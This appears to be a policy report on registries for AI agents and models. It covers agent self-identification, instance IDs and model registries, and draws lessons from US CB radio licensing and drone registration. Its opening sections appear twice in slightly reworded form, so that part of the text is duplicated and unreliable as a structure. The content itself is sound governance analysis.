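# Failed and Dormant Technology Registries and What They Imply for AI Agent IDs

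## What registries do, and what agent IDs and model registries would record

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code. When an agent acts on a website or inside someone's account, the people who run the website often cannot tell which system it is, or even that it is an AI system, and may have no way to find out who is responsible for it. One possible remedy is a registry, which is an official or shared list of things, or of the people responsible for them, each with an identifier. Cars, aircraft and companies all have registries. Lawmakers and officials have also set up or proposed registries for citizens band radios, drones, robots, software components and government algorithms, with much less success. Those attempts offer some evidence on how a registry of AI models or agents might fare.

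Most agents do little to identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Six sent websites the same kind of identifying text as the Chrome browser and connected from home or local internet addresses, which made their traffic resemble a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check where they came from. The index relies on public documents rather than tests, so actual practice may differ somewhat. By August 2026, signing had spread to several agents that run in the cloud, according to *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses. Other agents work inside the customer's own browser or app, where they may look to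 a service like an ordinary logged-in customer. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, complains that even when an agent identifies itself, the website never sees the person behind it, as reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026).

Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, shopped for users without identifying itself as an agent. Amazon won a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated it because it thought Amazon unlikely to prove that the tool "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).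 It left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The ruling is preliminary and concerns only one kind of law, but for now it gives shops little help in turning away agents that don't identify themselves.

### The six parts of a registry

A car number plate is a good model of a registry because all six of its working parts are easy to see.

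A registry needs someone with a duty to register. For a car, this is the keeper, not the manufacturer or every driver. The registry also needs a settled object. A plate number identifies one particular car, even among cars of the same make and colour. Finally, the registry needs a binding, which ties the number to the car. The usual binding is a plate, but a thief can unscrew or copy it, so manufacturers also stamp a serial number into the body.

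A car's registration number is useful only if someone reads it. A relying party is anyone who reads an identifier to decide how to treat its bearer, such as a police officer, a toll operator or the owner of a car park. Most relying parties can read the plate but cannot look up the name behind it. A registry also needs checkpoints, where someone refuses service, sale or permission to anything that is not registered. Cars face several checkpoints, since the police can take an unregistered car off the road and an insurer will want a car's number before covering it. Finally, the records need upkeep. Cars change hands and keepers move house, so the registry will have the wrong name or address unless somebody reports the change. In many countries, a yearly tax or inspection gives the keeper a reason to do so.

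The simplest measure of a registry is its coverage, or what share of those who should be registered actually are. But even with full coverage, people can't use a registry to find the responsible person if its addresses are out of date.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the number plate as an analogy for identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper proposes this because an agent is not a legal entity. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when a legal case requires it, much as internet providers share customer details with criminal investigators. The analogy is imperfect, partly because the person identified may not be the only one responsible, or responsible at all. A number plate identifies the car's keeper, who may not have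 been driving, and an agent's record could likewise identify an employee when a manager or the whole company shares the blame. Software is also harder to tie to a single record than a car, because anyone can copy a program in seconds and an agent can start other agents.

### What an AI registry could list

Software has no obvious equivalent of "this car." An AI registry could hold entries at any of five levels.

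| Level | Example | Question an entry could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company that trains AI models | Who builds these models, and whom can a regulator contact? |
| Model | One trained model, in a given version | How did the developer train and test it? |
| Deployed system | A chatbot or shopping agent that runs on one or more models | Which product sent this request? |
| Instance | One running copy, such as a single chat session or task | Which copy did this, and what else has it done? |
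| Person represented | The customer or company that set the task | Who authorised the action? |

Different parties may build and run the same agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes the developer, who builds a system, from the deployer, who runs it and serves it to users. Microsoft, for instance, deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 in its own products.

People who agree that AI needs a registry can want different lists. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. New York has begun to register such developers, while Estonia's agent code is a government identity for agents themselves. A list of developers is short and fairly easy to keep current, but it would not help a shop decide whether to accept an order from an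 AI agent.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes two things a registration might establish: that an AI agent took part in some activity, and which legal person is answerable for it. A bare identifier for the agent would not establish the second.

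## What registries do, and what agent IDs and model registries would record

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code. When an agent acts on a website or inside someone's account, the website's operators often cannot tell which system it is, or even that it is an AI system, and they may be unable to find out who is responsible for it. A registry could help. It is an official or shared list of things, or of the people responsible for them, each with an identifier. Cars, aircraft and companies all have registries. Lawmakers and officials have also set up or proposed registries for citizens band radios, drones, robots, software components and government algorithms, with much less success. Those attempts offer some evidence on how a registry of AI models or agents might fare.

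Most agents do little to identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six sent websites the same kind of identifying text as the Chrome browser and connected from home or local internet addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check where they came from. The index relies on public documents rather than tests, so the agents' actual behavior may differ somewhat.

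*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, reports that by August 2026 some agents that run in the cloud were signing their traffic. Others work inside the customer's own browser or app, where a service may see only an ordinary logged-in customer. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, complains that even when an agent declares itself, the website sees the agent and never the person behind it, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026).

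Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon later won a preliminary injunction that stopped Perplexity's tool from buying things for users on Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated it. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool "accessed" Amazon's servers in breach of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The ruling still stood after Amazon challenged it again in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling is preliminary and covers one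 kind of law, but for now it gives shops little help in turning away agents that do not identify themselves.

### The six parts of a registry

A car number plate is a good model of a registry because all six of its working parts are easy to see.

A registry needs someone to be responsible for registering. For a car, this is the keeper rather than the manufacturer or its drivers. The registry also has to define what each entry identifies. A plate number identifies one particular car, so two cars of the same make and colour have different numbers. The registry also needs a binding, which is whatever ties the number to the car. The usual binding is a plate, but a thief can unscrew or copy it, so manufacturers also stamp a serial number into the body.

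The number is useful only if relying parties read it. A relying party is anyone who reads an identifier to decide how to treat its bearer, such as a police officer, a toll operator or the owner of a car park. Most of them can read the plate but cannot look up the name behind it. A registry also needs checkpoints, where someone refuses service, sale or permission to anything unregistered. For example, the police can take an unregistered car off the road, and an insurer will want a car's number before covering it. Finally, the registry needs upkeep, because cars change hands and keepers move house. Unless somebody reports the change, the record will have the wrong name or address. In many countries a yearly tax or inspection gives the keeper a reason to report it.

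The simplest measure of a registry is its coverage, the share of those who should be registered who are. But even a complete registry won't lead anyone to the responsible person if its addresses are out of date.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares what it calls identity binding to a number plate. An agent is not a legal entity, so the paper proposes a process that authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to the agent or its actions. The link need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when a legal case requires it, much as internet providers share customer details with criminal investigators. A plate identifies the car's keeper, who may not have been driving, and an agent's record could likewise identify an employee when a manager or the whole company shares the blame. The analogy is limited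 because a car remains one object, whereas anyone can copy a program in seconds, and an agent can start further agents.

### What an AI registry could list

Software has no obvious equivalent of "this car." An AI registry could hold entries at any of five levels.

| Level | Example | Question an entry could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A company that trains AI models | Who builds these models, and whom can a regulator contact? |
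| Model | One trained model, in a given version | How did the developer train and test it? |
| Deployed system | A chatbot or shopping agent that runs on one or more models | Which product sent this request? |
| Instance | One running copy, such as a single chat session or task | Which copy did this, and what else has it done? |
| Person represented | The customer or company that set the task | Who authorised the action? |

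Several parties may be involved in building and running one agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the developer, who builds a system, from the deployer, who runs it and serves it to users. Microsoft, for instance, deployed OpenAI's systems in its own products but did not develop GPT-4.

People who agree that AI needs a registry can want different lists. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. New York has begun to register such developers, while Estonia's agent code is a government identity for agents themselves. A list of developers is short and fairly easy to keep current, but it would not help a shop decide whether to accept an order from an agent.

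An agent identifier alone might not help much either. It can show that an agent took part in an activity without showing which legal person is answerable, a distinction that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) draws in its survey of registration proposals. One of those proposals, by Werbach, follows corporate law and has tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds the agent's function, the responsible deployer, the data the agent may use and its degree of autonomy, and it offers deployers legal protections to encourage them to register.

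Identity is also different from permission. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software is making a request reveals little about whether to allow it. A service may instead need proof of delegation, a record that one party has granted another limited authority, including what the agent may do and until when. The service can sometimes check this without learning the user's name. Flanagan's main worry is that services could link an agent's activities to one another and to a person. For example, a user might ask an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and arrives in time for a job interview that their employer must not hear about. That request reveals much more than visiting a few airline websites would, and nobody involved in the booking needs all of it.

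### IDs for individual instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest proposal for IDs at the instance level. It defines an instance as a user together with a history of interaction, which is roughly one chat session. It proposes IDs at this level because copies of the same system can behave differently if users give them different instructions, one malfunctions or an attacker hijacks one.

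An ID in their scheme contains an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string with two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one specific to this instance. The attributes are any other information that could help someone decide how to deal with the instance. The proposed starting attributes are a system card (a document that describes the system and its test results), a database of past incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which a regulator can use to look up that plane's maintenance and incident history.

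The deployer would issue the ID, since it runs the system and can see when a user opens a new chat. A saved conversation would keep its ID when the user reloads it. If a user regenerates an answer and continues both branches, each branch would get its own ID, linked to their common ancestor.

The paper considers three ways to break the binding. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the reader, forge one in the deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing tools offer some defence against each: encrypted connections, digital signatures, and standards that tie a signed statement to a particular piece of content. None of these tools ensures that the attributes are accurate, an issue the paper sets aside.

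In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent creates sub-agents, some with other deployers, to make the calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from those IDs back to the original agent and its user. The paper acknowledges that the police might get there anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might mainly save time. They also don't help if the scammer picks deployers that issue no IDs, unless the telephone company refuses to connect agents without one.

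Several groups might insist on such a checkpoint. Governments have an interest in investigating fraud, and could require banks to ask for an ID before an AI system makes a large payment. Companies that run online services want to keep out abusive agents. Other users and businesses could refuse to deal with agents that have no ID, much as browsers warn people about websites without a valid security certificate. The paper nonetheless recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. It suggests that a service might slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in, which is much less strict than the checkpoint for cars.

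They concede several further limits:

- People may ignore IDs or misread them, and deployers may let them go stale. OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated its system card.
- A user can lend an ID, or use one to buy something and hand it on.
- If forgery is possible, an innocent user may face blame for what someone else's agent did.
- Records of an instance's activity could expose its user, and a government could force a deployer to name the person behind an ID.
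- Users may have to accept these risks anyway if agents with IDs come to deal mostly with one another.
- Some people run agents on their own computers, with no deployer to issue anything.

The last of these looks the most serious, and it has probably grown. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. By late 2025, models that anyone can download were less than a year behind the leading models, according to *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A person with something to hide can now run a capable agent that no deployer sees. The visibility paper suggests that companies that rent out computing power could watch for large deployments of this kind, though this would still miss small ones.

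### Incident response and adoption

Bengio and colleagues write that anyone investigating harm by an agent has to establish which system acted and under whose authority. In November 2025, they judged it too early to know whether agent identity schemes would work at scale. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the most specific account of how IDs would help. Today's access tokens each work for only one online service, and several users may share an internet address, but an ID could connect complaints about the same agent from different services. It could also tie sub-agents to the agent that started them. A deployer could then stop that one instance and leave the rest running.

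The 2025 paper also proposes a system for reporting incidents, because a deployer often cannot see how its agent affects others. Reports from affected parties would be especially valuable for agents that people run themselves. But those agents are also the least likely to carry an ID, and Chan and colleagues accept that someone who has dealt with an anonymous agent may have little to report. Existing AI incident databases are limited in another way, because governments and companies have no obligation to respond to what they collect.

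Adoption is a harder problem for IDs than for most safety measures. A tool that undoes an agent's mistakes is useful to the first company that installs it, whereas an ID is useful only if others recognise it. A service that deals only with agents could require an ID from every visitor. Most services also deal with people and ordinary software, which have no such ID, so requiring one would shut out legitimate traffic. The paper argues that large digital platforms will probably matter most for adoption, but warns that a dominant company could refuse to recognise its rivals' IDs. Wide adoption also doesn't guarantee quality. The paper cites research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

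### A national registry of large models

A registry of models would place the duty to register on developers, who are far fewer than agents or their users. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made the original case for one. It argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose, and could not tell who was training the most powerful models. It proposed that developers confidentially disclose to the government the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of any model over a capability threshold set just above GPT-4. The proposal included no safety standards or licensing, but it would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, and customers could ask a developer for evidence of registration.

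Hadfield and her co-authors expected that most people who registered would mean no harm. They argued that registration is useful because it separates these people from those who evade it, whom the police can then examine more closely. This works only if someone can find the unregistered models, and a list of registered ones does not reveal them. Customers are poorly placed to help because they see a product and may not know which model it uses.

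*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2024) works out the idea in detail. Developers would register a model before deployment and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. An entry would cover, among other things, the computing power used in training, the source of the training data, security measures and test results. Fines would be a percentage of annual turnover. The paper proposes a registration threshold above every model then in use, a change from the first proposal fourteen months earlier. Any registry that uses capability to define what it covers will need to make such revisions repeatedly.

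A government could use such a registry to learn a good deal about the most powerful models. But a shop could not use it to learn anything about the particular agent at its checkout, because one model can have millions of instances, each with a different user.

### How a registry can fail

Registries for earlier technologies have failed in five ways. A registry is ignored when a large share of the people it covers carry on without registering, even though the duty is in force and the list is open. It is struck down when a court rules the requirement unlawful. It is left empty when the organisations that should fill it enter little or nothing. It is repealed when the legislature or agency that created the duty withdraws it. It is never built when a parliament or an agency calls for it but nobody sets it up.

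These can overlap or follow one another, as when an agency drops a rule that most people already ignore. Repeal may also be sensible when a registry no longer justifies its cost, so it counts as a failure only when measured against the founders' purpose.

A dormant registry exists in law or on paper but is largely unfilled, unread or unenforced. A full registry that nobody consults is also dormant, but this is easy to miss because its coverage looks excellent.

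## Citizens band radio licences in the United States

Citizens band (CB) radio is a short-range, two-way voice service that the public uses for personal and business conversations. Transmitting on it in the United States once required a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and by 1978 more than 12 million people held one. The FCC abolished the licence in 1983 but kept many of its rules about the radios.

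The FCC created a citizens radio service in 1945, but suitable equipment was expensive. The FCC had issued only 40,000 licences by 1958, according to *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 1958 the FCC added a class of service on frequencies that suited cheaper radios. People came to call this class CB, and the FCC intended it for business, emergencies and necessary personal messages.

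### Why each user needed a licence

All CB users share the same channels, which numbered 23 for most of the boom and 40 afterwards. Two people transmitting on the same channel in the same area interfere with each other, and an overpowered radio can also disrupt neighbours' televisions and telephones. Federal law prohibited radio transmission without a licence, and the general prohibition is still in the U.S. Code (2020). Each CB licence came with a call sign, which the user had to say at the beginning and end of every transmission so that an FCC engineer who heard someone break the rules could find out who it was.

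Each licence was for a person or organisation, not a particular radio. *The Role of the Citizens Band Radio Service and Travelers Information Stations* (Rosenthal, 1978), a study for the federal civil defence agency, explained that the licence covered every radio the holder owned and that the holder's family could use them too. Holders could replace a radio without telling the FCC. Applicants had to be at least 18 but did not have to show technical skill or a need for a radio. The licence lasted five years.

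The call sign tied the licence to the user only weakly, because a CB radio transmitted no identifying number of its own. Listeners learned who was speaking only if the speaker chose to say so, whereas a number plate is visible whether or not the driver cooperates.

### The boom of the 1970s

CB became a craze in the mid-1970s. Truck drivers used it to warn one another about police radar and open weighing stations, and other motorists took it up. Annual sales first passed a million radios in 1973 and then at least doubled in each of the next three years, according to AP's *CB Radio Guide* (1977). Buyers could take a radio home without a licence, and many never applied for one.

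Those who did apply had to wait, some of them for months. The FCC received about 600,000 applications a month in early 1976, according to *C B Radio*, a newspaper article by one of its commissioners (Quello, 1976). Even the year before, an examiner had only about two minutes for each application. Quello acknowledged that the delays had often led people to transmit illegally. The FCC therefore introduced a temporary permit, Form 555-B, which let radio buyers start transmitting as soon as they had posted their application for a permanent licence.

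The FCC also cut the licence fee in March 1975 from $20 to $4, the fee listed in AMECO's *CB Rules & Regulations* (1976). GAO expected this to draw in some unlicensed users, though it noted that a copy of the rules cost $5.35 from the government printer, more than the licence. In January 1977 the FCC stopped charging for licences, after a court ruling on the fees federal agencies may charge. Applications peaked that month at almost a million. The free licence probably helped, but the FCC had also just expanded the service from 23 channels to 40, which gave people a reason to buy new radios.

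In its *Request for Authority to Dispose of Records* (1977), the FCC reported about 7,800 cubic feet of CB applications in federal storage and asked to destroy each form once it was six years old. Quello mentioned 5,000 to 6,000 items that the post office had returned because the address was wrong or the applicant had moved. That number is small compared with the millions of licences, but these people had applied and paid.

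The best figures for the growth of CB come from Rosenthal for 1968 and 1978, GAO for 1975 and AP for 1977.

| Date | Licences | Radios |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | About 800,000 | No figure |
| June 1975 | 1.5 million | Almost 6 million authorised |
| 1977 | No figure | About 20 million in use |
| May 1978 | Over 12 million | About 25 million |

Nobody knew how many people were transmitting without a licence. Subtracting licences from radios does not give the number, because one licence could cover several radios and a whole family. When FCC staff inspected trucks that had CB radios, nearly 57 percent of the operators were unlicensed, so about 43 percent had licences. Truckers had unusual reasons to stay anonymous, so the licensed share may well have been higher among other users. It may also have risen later, since GAO published this figure before the FCC introduced temporary permits and free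 licences.

### Nicknames, vans and fines

Licensed users also often withheld their call signs, using nicknames such as Silver Fox, Bootlegger and Mule Skinner instead. The FCC cited CB users for 9,600 violations in fiscal year 1974. A quarter of these were for failing to give a call sign, more than for any other offence. The true number was certainly higher, because the FCC often heard violations but could not tell whom to cite.

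Rosenthal points out that a nickname is easier than a call sign to pick out through noise, so evasion was not the only motive for using one. But several people could use the same nickname. This was a separate problem from coverage, because an FCC engineer who heard only "Silver Fox" could not use the register to identify the speaker even if that person was in it.

FCC engineers had to drive around with direction-finding equipment to find such people. GAO staff who went along saw them take as long as an hour to locate one violator. The FCC had concluded that it needed 13 travelling teams, but it had money for only four. By 1978 it had five special CB units with eight posts each, which meant one person for every 300,000 licence holders if every post was filled. Its district offices had about 120 technical and 50 clerical staff, who also policed every other kind of radio.

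Weak penalties made the problem worse. Before mid-1975, the FCC routinely reduced its $100 fines to $25. It assessed $488,000 in fines over fiscal years 1972 to 1974 and collected about $106,000. Federal prosecutors were reluctant to pursue such small sums when people refused to pay. According to the summary of their memo in the Knight Institute's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (2020), Justice Department lawyers told the Attorney General in February 1974 that the CB rules were "virtually unenforceable" because violations were hard to detect and prosecutors and courts thought them harmless.

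The FCC could not fine unlicensed users. It could send them a warning letter or ask the Justice Department to prosecute, which it did only in the most serious cases. The FCC estimated that about a third of serious violators had no licence, and other estimates ranged from 50 to 80 percent of all violators. Getting a licence therefore made a person easier to punish than an unlicensed neighbour who broke the same rules. The FCC asked Congress for power to fine unlicensed users, but in May 1978 Rosenthal still described them as outside the FCC's jurisdiction.

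In 1975 the FCC began to study a technical remedy for the nicknames, a rule that every new CB radio must transmit an identification code automatically. US regulators later took the same approach with drones. The FCC told GAO that the rule would not apply to the millions of radios already in use, so it would take six to eight years before most radios had the feature. It also said that some users would alter their radios to disable the feature, and that it would have to register each radio to its owner and update the record whenever someone sold one, which the existing licence had never required. It did not adopt the rule for CB.

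### The end of the licence

In 1976 the White House considered dropping the licence and invited the largest manufacturers and user groups to discuss it. *White House Meeting on CB Radio* (Keller, 1976) set out the plan for the meeting beforehand. Officials expected the groups to find the licence costly and unnecessary, but Lynn May of the White House staff reported afterwards that all of them wanted to keep it. They believed it reminded users that they were responsible for how they used their radios. They said the temporary permits had solved the problem of delay, and some thought shops might issue the permanent licence at the point of sale, as with firearms. The president's Council of Economic Advisers thought the licence was of no use for law enforcement, but May dropped the plan to abolish the licence because the people it was supposed to help opposed it.

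Federal law required a licence for each station, so the FCC could not drop individual CB licences until Congress changed the law. The *Communications Amendments Act of 1982* let the FCC authorise CB operation "by rule" if it found that this served the public interest. Under this kind of authorisation, anyone who meets the conditions in the published rules may transmit without applying or giving a name. The Act expressly required these users to obey all the other rules, and it extended the FCC's power to inspect radio stations to cover theirs.

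The FCC used the new power in 1983 to end individual CB licences. Almost anyone may now operate a CB radio, except foreign governments, US federal agencies and people under an FCC order to stop. The U.S. Code's *Licenses* section now also allows radios on some domestic flights to be operated without individual licences. The FCC's *Establishment of the Family Radio Service* (1996) created a very short-range service that never had individual licences.

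### Duties on users, makers and sellers

After 1983, users still had to follow FCC rules, which in the 1997 edition covered antenna height, transmitting power, amplifiers and the kinds of messages people could send. But with no register of users, the FCC depended more on controlling what people could buy.

Most of these controls already existed. The FCC had to approve the design of a CB transmitter before a manufacturer could sell it, a process then called type acceptance. Each model had to meet limits on things such as bandwidth and stray signals. Amplifiers were a known gap because a user could buy one for less than $85 that boosted a radio to about ten times its legal power. In January 1975 the FCC banned the import, sale and use of amplifiers that worked on CB frequencies. According to the FCC, a CB transmitter still needs certification.

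The 1982 Act spread the burden to companies that had nothing to do with CB by letting the FCC set minimum standards for home electronics, so that new televisions and stereos would be less prone to interference from nearby transmitters. ARRL's *New FCC Part 95 Personal Radio Services Rules Published in The Federal* (2018) reports that the FCC made it illegal from September 2019 to manufacture or import handheld radios that combine the Family Radio Service with certain other services.

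Controls on sales did not remove the need for rules on users. In *Public Law 106-521* (2000), Congress allowed state and local governments to enforce the FCC's rules on the use of CB equipment, probably because illegal equipment remained and the FCC could not deal with it alone.

### Whether the licence failed or equipment rules replaced it

There is a good case that the licence failed. The FCC wanted to use it to trace offenders, but could mainly trace people who gave their call signs. The licence also did not protect the service's intended users. When GAO surveyed businesses whose CB licences were about to expire, 31 percent did not intend to renew, and the most common reason for leaving was hobby chatter on crowded channels. Even the licence's defenders at the White House meeting valued it mostly as a symbol.

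The other reading is that equipment rules achieved the licence's aims better than the licence did. This is plausible for some of those aims. If a radio cannot exceed the power limit, nobody has to track down its owner for exceeding it. There were also far fewer companies to supervise than users. AP counted just over 70 that made or imported CB radios.

But equipment rules could not have dealt with most of the violations the FCC was finding, because manufacturers could do very little about them. Violations of six rules accounted for about 70 percent of the citations in fiscal year 1974. Five of the rules concerned what people said, how long they talked, which channel they used and whether they identified themselves. The sixth limited antenna height, which depends on how the user puts the antenna up.

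The FCC stopped pursuing much of this misconduct. In 1975 it took casual chat off the list of prohibited uses and decided that it would generally not monitor hobby conversations. The 1982 Act let it recruit CB users as volunteers, who could listen for violations, report them and send advisory notices, but could not penalise anyone. Equipment rules took over the control of power and frequencies, but nothing replaced the licence as a way to identify people.

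It is hard to say whether CB users were worse off as a result. Rosenthal thought in 1978 that their behaviour had not got worse as the FCC loosened its rules, and might have improved. The boom was also fading, with applications down to about a quarter of a million a month, so a drop in complaints after 1983 would not show that abolition had worked.

The failure doesn't show that licences for individual radio users can never work. The same 1982 Act kept them for amateur radio, a hobby service whose operators must pass an examination, and let experienced amateurs help run the examinations. Commenting on a later decision about radio technicians, Quello (1984) argued in *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* that a licence can save the FCC from tracking down trouble later if it ensures a minimum level of competence. He added that the FCC had for years been unwilling to pay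 for adequate tests. The CB licence required no test, so holding one didn't show that a person knew how to use a radio properly.

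## Drone registration and Remote ID in the United States

In December 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring most drone owners in the United States to register. A court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December. A newer rule, Remote ID, requires most drones to broadcast an identifying number by radio while they fly. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) studied much the same idea for CB radios in 1975 but never adopted it.

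The register listed more than a million drones by December 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). Remote ID has been slower to become useful. GAO's *Drones* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that the state, local and tribal police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID.

### The rule of December 2015

Federal law had long required owners to register their aircraft before flying them. The FAA regarded drones as aircraft, but for years it let hobbyists choose whether to register. Owners registered on paper and submitted evidence of ownership, such as a bill of sale. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) created a simpler online process for drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds at takeoff, including anything they carried.

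Owners had to register before their first outdoor flight, and children under 13 needed someone older to do it for them. A hobbyist gave a name, a street address and an email address, paid $5 and received one number to put on every drone they owned. A business paid $5 for each drone, received a separate number for each, and also had to give the make, model and any serial number. Registration lasted three years. Owners had 14 days to report a change in their details, and reporting it was free.

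A business's registration number identified one aircraft, while a hobbyist's number identified a person, like a CB call sign, and covered all of that person's aircraft. Some hobbyists had asked for a single number because they owned dozens of aircraft and found it too burdensome to register each one. The single number meant that the FAA could not tell from its register how many drones hobbyists had.

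The registration number was also hard to read from the ground. Some drones are too small to display a number visible from there, so owners could put it anywhere that someone could reach without tools, including inside the battery compartment. The number could help the police after a crash, or once they had found the pilot, who had to be able to show proof of registration, but it didn't help someone watching a drone overhead. The FAA hoped to use manufacturers' serial numbers eventually, but in 2015 nothing prevented two drones from having the same one.

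The FAA published the rule on 16 December 2015 and put it into force five days later. Agencies normally publish a draft and take comments first. The FAA had asked for views on registration in October, but it skipped that step for the rule because it expected a rush of new drones at the end of the year. It estimated that Americans would buy 1.6 million hobby drones that year, half of them in the last three months, and that many of the buyers would know little or nothing about aviation.

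The FAA had some reason to act quickly. It received 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014 and 1,133 in the first eleven months of 2015. In June 2015, a drone near a California wildfire grounded four firefighting aircraft for two and a half hours. Another drone had crashed on the White House grounds. The paper register also could not have handled the number of drones. The FAA estimated that registering every small drone on paper would cost owners and the agency more than $775 million over five years.

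Someone who failed to register could face a civil penalty of up to $27,500, or criminal penalties of up to a $250,000 fine and three years in prison. According to a task force that advised the FAA, these penalties dated from efforts to deter drug traffickers and tax evaders who hid their aircraft. The task force wanted milder penalties for drone owners who simply forgot to register. The FAA kept the maximums but said it would encourage registration through outreach and education, and could also take legal action.

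The rule included no mechanism to stop an unregistered person from buying or flying a drone. Some commenters had suggested software that would keep a drone grounded until its owner registered, which would have enforced registration without police. The FAA treated such ideas as outside the scope of the rule. Retailers did not have to check buyers' identities either. Torphy and Hardee (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the FBI Director had cited the lack of an identity check at purchase as one reason to expect a drone attack in the United States.

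### *Taylor v. Huerta*

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in the Washington, D.C., area, challenged the rule in court on 24 December 2015, three days after it took effect. His petition, *Taylor v FAA* (2015), relied on section 336(a) of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, under which the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The Act defined model aircraft as unmanned aircraft flown within the operator's sight, for hobby or recreation. The exemption applied only if owners also met other conditions, such as following a community organisation's safety guidelines. Taylor said that his aircraft qualified.

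Many of the people who responded to the FAA's questions in October had already cited the same section, and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University had warned the agency that a court might overturn the registration of non-commercial drones.

"Taylor is right," wrote the D.C. Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court that heard the case. *DC Circuit Shoots Down Drone Regulations* (Spivak and Deeks, 2017) summarises the FAA's two arguments. The FAA first argued that the 2012 Act had not affected its much older power to register aircraft, and that hobbyists had always had a duty to register, which it was only starting to enforce. The court disagreed because the rule created new requirements, fees and penalties, which made it a new rule about model aircraft. The FAA also argued that registration served one of the Act's purposes, to improve aviation safety. The court answered that it had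 to follow the statute as written and that Congress could change it.

Spivak and Deeks thought the case was closer than the court suggested, because another part of section 336 preserved the FAA's power to act against hobbyists who endangered the airspace. But they agreed with the court that the new duties and penalties probably made the registration requirement a new rule.

The court vacated the rule only as it applied to model aircraft, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*. Commercial drone rules were not at issue and stayed in force, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Federal Drone Registry Declared Unlawful*. The ruling still removed the legal requirement behind most registrations, because hobbyists held 764,830 of the 836,577. Spivak had heard from several former classmates who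 hoped to get their $5 back. At the end of May, the FAA was still telling owners on its website that they needed to register.

Congress reversed the result in December 2017 by ordering that the vacated rules "shall be restored to effect" (quoted on Rupprecht Law, the website of a lawyer who worked on the challenge). The D.C. Circuit (2018) noted the restoration when it ruled on another of Taylor's cases. In 2018 Congress also narrowed the exemption for hobbyists and made clear that the rules on registration and remote identification generally applied to them.

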